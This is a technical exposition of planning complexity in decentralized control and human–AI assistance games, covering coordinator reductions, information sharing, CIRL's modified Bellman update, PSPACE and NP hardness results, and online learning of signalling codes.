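Turning a Dec-POMDP into a POMDP can make the problem exponentially larger, so it doesn't avoid the NEXP-completeness result. If partner i has |Pᵢ| possible private situations, the coordinator must track |S| × |P₁| × |P₂| hidden states and choose among |A₁|^|P₁| × |A₂|^|P₂| pairs of prescriptions.

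The tiling task of Bernstein and colleagues is an extreme case. Each prescription is a complete tiling of the board, so choosing one is as hard for the coordinator as solving the original puzzle.

The table compares several sharing patterns at the fifth step of a task. Each partner has two possible actions and receives one of two observations at the start of every step. As before, the partners' own past actions don't add to the count.

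| What the partners share | Common information at step 5 | Private observations | Possible prescriptions for each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at once | Everything so far | None | 2 |
| Everything, one step late | Steps 1 to 4 | Step 5 | 4 |
| Everything, three steps late | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3 to 5 | 256 |
| Everything, after every third step | Steps 1 to 3 | Steps 4 and 5 | 16 |
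| Past actions only | Actions from steps 1 to 4 | Steps 1 to 5 | About 4.3 billion |
| Nothing | None | Steps 1 to 5 | About 4.3 billion |

With full, immediate sharing, a prescription is simply an action. With delayed sharing, the number of prescriptions stops growing once the delay has passed, but it rises steeply with the length of the delay. Increasing the delay from three steps to four would raise the number from 256 to 65,536. When partners share periodically, every three steps, the number rises from 4 to 16 to 256 and then drops back to 4, so periodic sharing is easier to handle than a constant delay of three steps.

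If the partners share only their actions, their private observations accumulate for as long as the task lasts. Nayyar and colleagues can extend their results to an infinite horizon for the other sharing patterns if the memories stay bounded, but not for this one. Seeing each other's actions still helps the partners coordinate, because the actions update the common belief. If they share nothing, the coordinator never observes anything and the common belief depends only on past prescriptions, so the coordinator can write the entire plan before the task starts.

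Sharing turns private information into common information without reducing the total. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, proved a lower bound for partners who remember all their own observations and actions. At step t, the number of possible shared histories times the number of possible combinations of private information is at least (|O| × |A|)^(t−1), where |O| and |A| count the joint observations and joint actions. For the partners in the table, the bound is 16^(t−1), which is 65,536 at step 5 and about 69 billion at step 10.

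It is still much better for common information to grow than for private information to grow. An extra shared history adds one more case to solve, and many histories lead to the same common belief, while an extra private situation multiplies the number of prescriptions in every case.

Liu and Zhang show that if partners share information but nothing else is assumed, even finding a plan that neither can improve much alone is PSPACE-hard. Their quasi-polynomial algorithms require both sharing and observations that reveal enough about the state.

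### When actions become signals

Control theorists had found much earlier that a problem's information structure, meaning who knows what and when, can affect its difficulty more than its size does. The clearest results are for linear-quadratic problems, in which the state is a list of numbers that changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the objective is quadratic. With a single controller, the best action is a linear function of its information and is easy to compute.

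In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that linear rules are not always best when there are two controllers. The first sees a number exactly and can shift it, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second sees the shifted number through noise and tries to cancel it. The first controller's action therefore both changes the number and signals its new value to the second. A linear rule shifts the number in proportion to its size. Moving every number to one of two widely separated values can work better, because the second controller can tell them apart despite the noise. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, confirm that a two-value rule of this kind beats the best linear rule for the standard version of the problem.

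In 1972, Ho and Chu identified a condition under which partners don't need to signal to each other. Information is partially nested if, whenever one partner's action affects what another partner later knows, the second partner also knows everything the first knew when acting. The second partner then can't learn anything new about the first partner's information from the action. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) explains that linear-quadratic problems with this property have a linear optimal solution and can be rewritten as convex optimization problems, which are much easier to solve.

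The condition holds when partners share everything with a one-step delay. One partner's action at step 4 can affect what the other observes at step 5, but by then the observations that led to it are in the shared memory. With a two-step delay, those observations are still private at step 5, so the action can signal them to the other partner. Nguyen and Malikopoulos (2026) write in *Policy Improvement From Private Information For Decentralized LQG Teams* that the best policy under delayed sharing isn't guaranteed to be linear, and that in general even the best linear policy is unknown.

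In 1971, Witsenhausen asserted that optimal policies have a simple form under any delay, with a belief about the world replacing the shared data. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) presents Varaiya and Walrand's later counterexample, which has only two partners, three steps and a delay of two steps. Nayyar and colleagues' common belief also covers what each partner has privately seen and done since the last shared step.

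Free extra data can't make the partners worse off, but it can make the best plan harder to find. A paper by You and Zhang considers partners who start to share an action that the others couldn't previously detect. If they don't also share the observations behind it, the action becomes a signal of those observations, and the information may no longer be partially nested. The best policy may then be nonlinear, or there may be no best policy, only an endless series of better ones.

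*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) finds a similar pattern in Dec-POMDPs with finitely many states. Problems without a nested structure are intractable in general, and the paper gives conditions under which extra sharing preserves that structure. Assistance games lack it because the assistant sees the human's actions but not the goal behind them. The coordinator's method still applies to these games.

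### What the partners must agree on

The common-information approach assumes that the partners know the model, including the reward and the probabilities of every transition and observation. Otherwise they can't update the common belief. *Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized Stochastic Control Systems with Partial History Sharing* (2020) relaxes this assumption. It first sets up the coordinator's problem as if the model were known, then uses a learning algorithm to solve it when parts of the model are missing.

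The partners must also remember everything they have shared. If they forgot some of it, they could no longer calculate the new common belief from the old one. Their private memories can be limited, as long as the rules for what to keep are fixed and don't depend on the shared data. If the rules did depend on that data, the coordinator's hidden state would have to include the entire shared history and would grow at every step.

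Finally, the partners must agree on their policies before they start. Each can do the coordinator's calculations alone, but this works only if both reach the same answer, and there may be more than one optimal plan. In the channel example, when both devices are equally likely to have a packet, giving the turn to either one is often equally good. If each device solves the problem separately and gives the turn to itself, they collide whenever both have something to send.

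## What changes when the goal is the human's only secret?

The common-information approach takes a lot of computation when partners hold a lot of private information. An assistance game has very little, because only the human's goal is private and it never changes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this game and showed that it is much easier to plan for than a general Dec-POMDP.

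Assistance games were meant to improve on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and infers their reward function. A machine that adopted that reward function as its own would be useless. After watching someone make coffee every morning, it would start making coffee for itself. The standard method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for people who try to teach the machine. In an assistance game, the human's goal determines the score for both partners, and the human can take into account that the assistant doesn't know the goal.

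### The game

An assistance game is a tuple ⟨S, A₁, A₂, T, Θ, R, P₀, H⟩. Most of its elements are the same as in a Dec-POMDP. The new ones are Θ, the set of possible goals, and P₀, a probability distribution over starting states and goals that both partners know. Play goes as follows:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a goal θ from P₀. Only the human sees the goal.
2. At each step, both partners see the state s and choose their actions, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
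3. Both score R(s, a₁, a₂; θ), and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the game run forever and give later rewards less weight, but a fixed horizon makes the counting simpler.

The transition function T doesn't depend on the human's goal θ, so the goal doesn't change how actions affect the world. The assistant also doesn't observe the rewards, because a single reward could reveal the goal. Its policy can use only the states and actions so far.

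### The reduction

The coordinator from the common-information approach observes this shared history, h. The human's private information is the goal θ, so the human's prescription γ lists one action for each possible goal. The assistant has no private information, so its prescription is a single action. The coordinator's hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S| × |Θ| possible values.

The coordinator can match any pair of policies π₁(h, θ) and π₂(h) by prescribing γ(θ) = π₁(h, θ) for every θ, together with the action π₂(h). The rest of the proof is the same as in the general method. The partners can work out the coordinator's prescriptions for themselves, and they earn the same expected reward with or without a coordinator.

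When the goal is the human's only secret, the number of hidden states doesn't depend on the length of the task. A kitchen with 125 possible counters and two dishes has 250 hidden states, however long the partners cook. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state also includes the partners' private observations, so the number of hidden states grows as the task goes on.

The coordinator can see s, so its only uncertainty is about θ. The assistant has exactly the same information, so its belief b(θ) is also the coordinator's. When the human takes action a₁ under prescription γ, the update is

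b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if γ(θ) = a₁, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise.

The new state provides no further evidence about the goal, because T is the same for every goal. The standard theory of POMDPs then implies that at least one optimal pair of policies has the assistant's action depend only on s and b, and the human's only on s, b and θ.

The human's policy does need b. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on s and θ, but the theorem doesn't show this, and it isn't true in general. Suppose there is one tomato on the counter. If the human put it there to indicate soup, the assistant already knows the goal. If the assistant put it there, the human may still need to spend a step revealing the goal, even though the counter looks the same in both cases.

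### Avoiding the list of prescriptions

The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator has |A₁|^|Θ| × |A₂| actions to choose from. With three actions for each partner and four goals, that is 3⁴ × 3 = 243 actions.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid enumerating them. Their planner starts from a conditional plan for the assistant, σ = (a₂, v), where a₂ is the assistant's next action and v gives the plan to follow after each action the human might take. In the kitchen, for example, the assistant might prepare bread, then add meat if the human also prepared bread, or a tomato if the human prepared a tomato. (The two actions determine the next counter. When chance also affects the state, v needs an entry for each combination of human action and new state.)

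Let α_σ(s, θ) be the expected reward from following σ when the state is s and the goal is θ. If the human takes action a₁ now and acts optimally afterwards, the pair can expect

Q_σ(s, θ, a₁) = R(s, a₁, a₂; θ) + Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) α_{v(a₁)}(s′, θ), summing over s′.

The modified Bellman update then assumes that the human takes the best action:

α_σ(s, θ) = max over a₁ of Q_σ(s, θ, a₁).

This form comes from Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Malik and colleagues write the reward as a function of the state alone.

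The update gives the same answer as trying every prescription. For a fixed σ, the coordinator's expected reward from prescription γ is Σ b(θ) Q_σ(s, θ, γ(θ)), summed over the goals θ. Each entry of γ appears in only one term of the sum, so the planner can choose the best action for each goal separately. With four goals and three actions, it compares 12 numbers instead of scoring 81 prescriptions. The choices for different goals affect one another only through how the assistant interprets the human's actions, and fixing σ fixes that interpretation.

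The person-by-person approach also finds one partner's best reply to the other's plan, but it can get stuck on a bad pair of plans. The modified update avoids this because the planner finds the human's best reply to every assistant plan that might be optimal before picking the best combination.

The shortcut relies on the human knowing both s and θ. A human who was unsure of either would have to average over the possibilities instead of choosing an action for each one separately.

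An example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows the update at work. A human and an assistant make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. The goal θ is a number between 0 and 1: a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose the assistant's plan is to make 90 of whichever item the human made two of, and 50 of each if the human made one of each. The human's three options then lead to these totals:

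- Two staples: 92(1 − θ)
- One of each: 51
- Two paperclips: 92θ

The human should therefore make one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). There are infinitely many possible goals, so no planner could list the prescriptions, but comparing three numbers gives the right action for any goal. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. Making one of each gives up 0.02, but it gets the assistant to produce goods worth 50 instead of 45.9.

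### Humans who make mistakes

Malik and colleagues also adapt the update to imperfect humans. They replace the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. In a common model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), so a human with a high β rarely chooses badly.

Their optimality proof for the version with the maximum doesn't extend to this one. Suppose β = 1, the right action leads to a reward of 10 and a mistake leads to 0. The human almost never makes the mistake, and the expected reward is 9.9995. If the assistant instead replies to the mistake in a way that raises its reward to 5, the human makes it nearly 150 times as often, and the expected reward falls to 9.967. Value iteration, the planning method that uses the update, works backwards from the last step, so it keeps this reply because it is better once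 the mistake has happened. It can therefore discard the plan that is better overall. With an imperfect human, the result may still be a good plan, but it isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

### How much faster it is

Malik and colleagues timed exact value iteration with both updates on two-ingredient versions of the kitchen, where each partner has three actions. They used a computer with 16 GB of memory.

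| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. The number of two-step plans accounts for most of this pattern. A plan consists of a first action and a continuation for each of the three actions the human might take. With 27 coordinator actions there are 27⁴ = 531,441 plans, and with 81 there are about 43 million, an 81-fold increase. The running time rose 89-fold. With 243 actions there would be about 3.5 billion plans. The modified update has only 3⁴ = 81 two-step plans, however many recipes there are. Its running time still rises slowly because it has to store a value for each recipe.

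Adding ingredients slowed both versions much more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard update did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The modified update also improved approximate solvers. With an hour of computing time, point-based value iteration, which plans for only a sample of beliefs, reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with three to seven ingredients when it used the modified update. The standard version reached the maximum with three and four ingredients but earned nothing with five. The results were less clear for POMCP, which estimates the value of plans by simulating random futures. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, it averaged 0.631 (±0.221) with the modified update and 0.429 (±0.183) without it, but the scores varied widely.

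In a second test domain, a rover collects rocks on a 5 × 5 grid without knowing which types its human operator values. When the rover could take more than one step per turn, standard POMCP ran out of memory almost immediately. The modified version found the optimal policy within two hours when both partners could take two steps per turn.

### What stays exponential

The assistant's plan must still include a reply to every action the human might take. If N plans cover the remaining steps, there are |A₂| × N^|A₁| plans that start one step earlier. With three actions each, the number of plans grows from 3 for one step to 81 for two, about 1.6 million for three, and about 12 billion billion for four. Value iteration discards plans that are never the best, but in the worst case too many remain. An extra ingredient raises the exponent, which helps explain why adding ingredients increased the computation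 so much more than adding recipes did. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, acknowledge the exponential improvement but still consider this planning intractable for an assistant that must compute its strategy as it goes.

A different method avoids the explosion over time. By the update rule for b, each human action either rules a goal out or leaves its relative probability unchanged. The belief is therefore always the prior restricted to the goals that remain. Four goals allow only 15 such beliefs, one for each non-empty set of remaining goals, and |Θ| goals allow 2^|Θ| − 1. The game is then an ordinary MDP with |S| × (2^|Θ| − 1) states. (If the starting state carries information about the goal, each starting state needs its own list of beliefs.)

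For any fixed number of goals, this MDP can be solved exactly in time polynomial in the horizon and the numbers of states and actions. A discounted infinite-horizon game can also be solved exactly, even though exact infinite-horizon planning is undecidable for POMDPs in general. This result follows directly from the definitions, not from a published theorem. Standard value iteration ran out of memory on a problem with only 15 reachable beliefs because it planned for every conceivable belief.

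The method requires the human to follow the prescription exactly. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, no action rules out a goal, and the number of possible beliefs grows with the length of the history.

### The complexity class

Value iteration with the modified update can be exponential in the length of the task, and the method based on remaining goals is exponential in the number of goals. The game's complexity class shows whether another method could avoid both kinds of exponential growth.

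Planning for a POMDP is in PSPACE when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. But the memory bound is polynomial in the size of the problem's written tables, and the coordinator's list of actions is exponentially long, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to the coordinator's problem.

A direct argument closes the gap by showing that assistance games with such horizons are in PSPACE. The planner explores the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, as it would for a POMDP, and tries each prescription in turn at every point. A prescription has only |Θ| entries, so the planner can overwrite each one with the next, and the whole search needs only polynomial memory. Bernstein and colleagues showed that general Dec-POMDPs, by contrast, are NEXP-complete. The PSPACE result is also a derivation rather than a published theorem, but *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*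 (2011) reports a similar result for MDPs whose compact descriptions stand for very large tables. Planning for them is PSPACE-complete if policies can depend on the history and the horizon is no longer than the written input.

Searches found no published proof that assistance games are PSPACE-hard. The hardness of hidden-goal MDPs doesn't imply it, because the human in those problems follows a fixed rule, which can be arbitrary and can encode a hard problem. In an assistance game, the planner chooses the human's rule. Liu and Zhang proved a PSPACE-hardness result by adding a passive partner to a POMDP, but their construction leaves part of the world's state hidden, which an assistance game doesn't allow.

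However, a short construction shows that assistance games are PSPACE-hard. It uses a standard PSPACE-complete problem about true-or-false variables that receive their values in a fixed order. A player chooses the values of some of them, and the rest can turn out either way. There is also a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". The question is whether the player has a strategy that always satisfies every clause. The problem translates into an assistance game as follows:

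1. Chance picks one clause as the human's goal, with equal probabilities.
2. The variables receive their values in order. The assistant sets the player's variables, and coin flips set the others. Both partners see each value, but the state records only the latest variable and its value.
3. After each value appears, the human either passes or makes a claim. A claim ends the game. It pays 1 if the latest value satisfies the human's clause and 0 otherwise.

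If the player has a winning strategy, the assistant can follow it and the human can make a claim as soon as a value satisfies the goal clause, which gives an expected reward of 1. Conversely, if the expected reward is 1, the human's claim succeeds for every clause and every sequence of coin flips. The human only passes before making the claim, so the assistant's choices can't depend on which clause is the goal. The assistant must therefore be following a single strategy that satisfies every clause.

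Deciding whether the partners can reach an expected reward of 1 thus also solves the original problem. Together with the membership argument, this makes assistance games PSPACE-complete for horizons shorter than the number of states. Unless P = PSPACE, no planning method can run in time polynomial in both the number of goals and the length of the task. Short tasks can be hard too: *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that planning even a single exchange is NP-hard.

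### When there is nothing more to learn

Planning becomes easy once the assistant can't get any more information about the goal. This happens, for instance, when the human leaves and the assistant carries on alone. From then on the belief b is fixed, and the states and actions that follow have the same probabilities whatever θ is. The planner can therefore average the rewards over the goals before it starts planning:

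R̄(s, a₂) = Σ b(θ) R(s, a₂; θ), summing over θ.

The assistant now faces an ordinary MDP with reward function R̄, and a planner can solve it in polynomial time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for apprenticeships, in which the human and the assistant first take turns during a learning phase, and then the assistant works alone.

In the office-supplies example, suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and that all values of θ are equally likely at the start. After seeing two staples, the assistant can infer that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. Making 90 staples then has an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for making 50 of each and 15 for making 90 paperclips, so the assistant should make staples.

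Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the result in terms of the average goal, which works here because the reward is linear in θ. In general, the assistant has to average the rewards. Suppose a soup needs either one spoonful of salt or three, with equal odds, and any other amount ruins it. The average goal is two spoonfuls, which ruins the soup. An assistant that averages the rewards chooses one or three and is right half the time.

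The assistant wastes information if it acts on the average reward too early. If it had to produce the office supplies before seeing what the human made, its best choice would be 50 of each, worth 50. If it first watches a human who simply makes two of the more valuable item, its output is worth 67.5 on average.

### What the results assume

The reduction and the faster update rest on five assumptions:

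1. **Both partners see the state and all actions.** Otherwise, private observations can accumulate and the coordinator's hidden state grows with the length of the task. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that finding an optimal pair of policies is then NEXP-hard in general.

2. **They share a prior.** The human has to know the assistant's belief in order to predict its response. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that either partner can calculate this belief, because both know P₀ and the human's policy. If the human misjudges where the assistant started, the two calculations diverge.

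3. **The goal is fixed.** If the human could change their mind partway through, a goal that the assistant had ruled out could become possible again. The belief would no longer be just the prior restricted to the remaining goals.

4. **The human knows the goal.** Someone still discovering what they like would have to average over possible goals, so the planner couldn't choose the best action for each goal separately. What they learned along the way could also become new private information.

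5. **A planner chooses both policies together, and both partners follow them.** The assistant's belief depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both partners is "clearly infeasible in reality".

The fifth assumption matters even when both partners are perfectly rational, as an example from Hadfield-Menell shows. A human demonstrates a route to a robot in a place where lava makes no difference, and the robot later has to choose between a region with lava and one without. The human has one of two equally likely goals, which differ only in whether lava is good or bad. Two routes are equally good to demonstrate, so the partners can agree that the first means "lava is good" and the second means "lava is bad". The opposite code works just as well, but if the partners use different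 codes, the robot always makes the wrong choice. If they have no code, the human picks a route at random and the robot guesses, and neither can do better by changing only their own policy.

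## Why can helping be hard even in a single exchange?

In the lava example, both codes were equally good, and the partners only had to agree on one. When there are more goals than signals, some goals have to share a signal, and some ways of grouping them are much better than others. Finding the best grouping can be computationally hard even if the task ends after the human acts once and the assistant replies once.

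Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this exchange on its own and repeated over many rounds. In each round, the human sees a goal θ and takes an action a₁. The assistant sees the action but not the goal, and replies with an action a₂. Both then receive a reward r(a₁, a₂; θ) between 0 and 1. No state of the world carries over to the next round, so any difficulty must come from the hidden goal.

A human policy assigns an action to each goal, and an assistant policy assigns a reply to each human action. Together they form a code, because they determine what each human action means. There are |A₁|^|Θ| × |A₂|^|A₁| possible codes.

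### A code for six dishes

Suppose a human is about to cook one of six equally likely dishes, and the assistant can lay out one of three trays of ingredients. Tray A suits dishes 1, 2 and 3, tray B suits dishes 4, 5 and 6, and tray C suits dishes 2, 3, 4 and 5. The human can nod or wave, and neither gesture affects the cooking. The reward is 1 if the tray suits the dish and 0 otherwise.

| How the partners choose | Reply to a nod | Reply to a wave | Dishes that work |
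|---|---|---|---|
| No signalling | C | C | 4 of 6 |
| Greedy choice | C | A | 5 of 6 |
| Best code | A | B | 6 of 6 |

Without signals, the assistant should always lay out tray C. A greedy planner also starts with tray C, because it suits the most dishes, then adds whichever tray suits the most of the remaining ones. Adding either A or B covers only one more dish, so the greedy code works for five of the six. The best code works for all six without using tray C. The human nods for dishes 1 to 3 and waves for dishes 4 to 6.

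This game has 2⁶ × 3² = 576 codes. Malik and colleagues' shortcut fixes the assistant's replies first, so the planner has only nine assistant policies to compare. But with 100 trays and 20 signals, there are more than 10²⁰ ways just to choose which 20 trays to use.

### Why 63% is the limit

Choosing the trays is an old problem called maximum coverage. Given a collection of sets and a number k, the task is to pick k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any maximum coverage problem can become an assistance game:

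1. Each element becomes a goal, and all goals are equally likely.
2. Each set becomes an assistant action, which earns 1 if the goal is in the set and 0 otherwise.
3. The human has k signals, which don't affect the reward.

Any k sets give a code that works for every goal they contain, since the human can send the signal for a set that includes the goal. An assistant with a fixed reply to each of k signals uses at most k sets, so it fails for any goal outside them, whatever the human's policy. Random replies don't help, because for any human policy a planner can quickly compute the best fixed reply to each signal, and these replies earn at least as much. The best code therefore earns exactly the largest fraction of elements that k sets can contain, and a code that earns some percentage of the optimum gives a choice of sets that contains at least that percentage of the most elements k sets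 can contain.

In 1998, Feige proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage. The same limit therefore applies to assistance. It is NP-hard to distinguish a game in which some code works for every goal from one in which every code fails for more than a third of the goals.

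The number comes from a construction that resembles the two-witness proof for Dec-POMDPs. A checker questions k separated witnesses about a supposed solution to a logic puzzle, and Feige turns their possible answers into sets of points. If the witnesses answer from a real solution, the k sets chosen for a check cover all its points without overlapping. If no solution exists, the answers mostly conflict, and the sets overlap as randomly chosen sets would. Each set covers 1/k of the points, so together the k sets miss a fraction (1 − 1/k)^k, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows.

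The hardness result requires both many goals and many signals. If the number of signals is fixed at, say, three, a planner can try all |A₂|³ assistant policies in polynomial time. If the number of goals is fixed instead, it can try every human policy and compute the assistant's best replies to each.

### Diminishing returns

A planner can still get close to the 63% limit because each extra option for the human adds less when there are already others. To make this precise, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues write an assistant policy as a set S of pairs, each containing a human action and the assistant's reply. For a human with goal θ, the value of S is the reward from the best pair:

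V_θ(S) = max r(a₁, a₂; θ) over the pairs (a₁, a₂) in S.

Adding a pair x raises this value only if x beats the best pair already there, and a larger set has a best pair at least as good. So for any S′ contained in S,

V_θ(S ∪ {x}) − V_θ(S) ≤ V_θ(S′ ∪ {x}) − V_θ(S′).

A function with this property is called submodular, and averaging such functions over the goals gives another submodular function. In the kitchen, tray A adds three dishes to an empty plan but only one to a plan that already includes tray C.

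For maximum coverage, submodularity is enough to make the greedy method work reasonably well. *Covering Problems* (Chekuri, 2018) gives the standard proof. At each step, adding all of the best k sets would close the gap between the current coverage and the optimum, so at least one of them would close 1/k or more of it. The greedy method picks the set that adds the most, so it closes at least that much. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the gap, and after k steps the method covers at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum. With two signals this is 75%, or 4.5 of the six dishes, so the greedy code had to work for at least five.

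The guarantee is weaker when the human's action also advances the task, because the signals are then no longer interchangeable. Suppose the human is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich, and can either stir or chop. If the human stirs, both of the assistant's possible replies lead to soup. If the human chops, one reply leads to soup and the other to a sandwich. Each combination of action and reply produces one of the two dishes, so a greedy planner may start by pairing the chop with the soup reply. Stirring also leads to soup, so the resulting plan succeeds only half the time. Pairing the chop with the sandwich reply would have let the human get either dish, since stirring still leads to soup.

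Half of the optimum is also the worst the greedy method can do in such games. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (Buchbinder and Feldman, 2024) describes how later researchers recovered the full 63% with a slower, randomized algorithm, then gives a deterministic one that comes as close to 63% as desired. The deterministic algorithm starts with a complete choice and keeps swapping items. Swapping would also fix the greedy code for the six dishes, since replacing tray C with tray B makes it perfect. Plain swapping guarantees only half of the optimum in general, so the new algorithm scores each swap by its effect on many parts of the choice as well as on the whole.

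The usefulness of a guarantee of 63% of the best reward depends on which outcome has a reward of 0. Suppose a ruined meal has a reward of 0, a meal made without help has 0.9, and a meal made with perfect help has 1. A code with a reward of 0.65 then meets the guarantee but is much worse than leaving the human alone. The guarantee is most useful when a reward of 0 means that the assistant failed to help but did no harm.

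### Learning a code together

In the setting so far, one planner chooses the whole code and knows how likely each goal is. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also ask whether two separate learners can find a good code over T rounds without knowing the goals in advance. The goal may change in any pattern from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play starts. After each round the assistant sees the reward, which it couldn't do in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game. The human, who knows the goal, can also work out what any other code would have earned.

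They measure success by assistance regret. For a fraction α,

α-assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed code in hindsight) − (total reward the partners earned).

Suppose each of the six dishes comes up 100 times in 600 rounds. The best code earns 600, so with α = 1 − 1/e the target is about 379. Partners who used the greedy code throughout would earn 500, so their regret would be about −121. The benchmark is a fixed code, not an assistant that knows the goal, so it also fails for some goals if there are too few signals.

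The learning method starts with an imaginary central planner that chooses both policies before each round. *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues, 2023), on which the method builds, lets a planner choose fractions of options. For example, the planner might reply to a nod with half of tray B and half of tray A, and to a wave with half of tray C and half of tray A. Dish 4 then gets half its ingredients from tray B and half from tray C, so it counts as fully served in the relaxed problem. Allowing fractions turns a search over discrete choices into a continuous one, for which standard learning algorithms exist.

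The assistant can't lay out half a tray, so the planner picks a whole tray for each signal at random, using the fractions as probabilities. Dish 4 then has a suitable tray with probability 1 − ½ × ½ = 75%. With more signals and smaller fractions, this probability can fall towards 1 − 1/e ≈ 63% but no lower, so the final guarantee is again 63%. The central planner's regret grows in proportion to √T.

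Without a central planner, the partners divide the learning unequally. The human runs the planner's algorithm and follows the human half of its code. The assistant doesn't see the goals and can't do the same, so it keeps a separate simple learner for each human action and updates only the one for the action it has just seen. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the partners' regret is at most the sum of two parts, plus a small allowance for bad luck:

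- the regret of the central planner;
- the reward the assistant loses while it catches up with changes in the human's code.

The human should therefore keep a stable code while the assistant adapts to it. The human's version of the planner changes its code only about √T times. An assistant tracking p different codes loses about √(T × p), which is T^(3/4) when p = √T.

The partners can reduce the loss to about √T if they agree beforehand on a way to announce changes. Whenever the code changes, the human plays a secret random sequence of actions as an alert and then spells out the assistant's new policy. With ten actions for each partner and a million rounds, the alert takes 12 actions and the policy takes 10, and the human ignores the current goal during those 22 rounds. The chance that the alert ever appears by accident is at most one in a million. No method can do better than √T in general,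 because even if the human had only one available action, the assistant would still need to learn which reply is best.

| | Without an agreed announcement | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of regret | T^(3/4) | √T |
| T = 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| T = 1,000,000 | About 31,600 | 1,000 |

The table leaves out logarithms and factors for the number of actions, which matter in practice. The slower bound multiplies T^(3/4) by |A₁|^(5/4) × |A₂|^(3/4), which is 100 when each partner has ten actions. The product is smaller than T only after 100 million rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing for any realistic number of meals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that these factors may be larger than necessary. They also leave open whether partners can reach √T without agreeing on anything in advance.

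An efficient learner can't beat the 63% limit by playing more rounds. If it could do better in the long run, one could turn a hard coverage problem into an assistance game, let the learner play it with random goals, and check whether any of its codes beat the threshold. That would solve an NP-hard problem with a fast randomized algorithm that never wrongly answers yes. Problems with such algorithms form the class RP, which complexity theorists don't expect to contain all of NP.

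### When preferences react to the help

The learning results require that goals don't depend on what the partners did before. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no learner can keep up when goals do depend on past behavior. In their example, the assistant has to name which of three goals applies, but there are only two signals. The partners may choose their policies at random, but they do so independently in each round.

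To succeed more than half the time for a particular goal, the partners need a signal to which the assistant replies with that goal more than half the time. Each signal can do this for only one goal. With two signals and three goals, at least one goal therefore has a success rate of at most one half, and an adversary who knows the partners' probabilities can choose that goal every round. But one of the three goals came up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed code that gives up on that goal would have succeeded in at least two thirds of them. Compared with that code, the partners lose at least 1/6 of a reward per round on average, however long they play.

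With k signals and more than k goals, the expected regret is at least T × (k − 1)/(2k + 2) for any k of 2 or more. This regret is measured against the full value of the best code, whereas the learning methods guarantee only 63% of that value. With two signals, the best code's value is two thirds and 63% of that is 42%, so partners who succeed half the time already exceed the guarantee. With four or more signals, the value is at least 80% and 63% of that is just over one half, so the adversary prevents partners from meeting even the weaker guarantee.

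Real people's preferences do change in response to help. Someone who has been given soup all week may want a sandwich. But that change is far more predictable than those in the proof, which requires a person whose next wish is always the one the partners are worst prepared for. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible way of reacting to help, but guarantees for particular ways may still be possible.

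### A signal for every goal

The coding problem disappears if the human has a free signal for every goal and the assistant understands these signals. The planner can then choose the best pair of actions for each goal separately, which takes |Θ| × |A₁| × |A₂| comparisons. The adversary's argument also fails, because every goal has a signal.

All three conditions matter. If there are too few signals, some goals have to share a signal. If sending a signal uses up time or ingredients, the partners must weigh that loss against the information the signal gives. And if the assistant doesn't know what the signals mean, the partners face the same problem as in the lava example.

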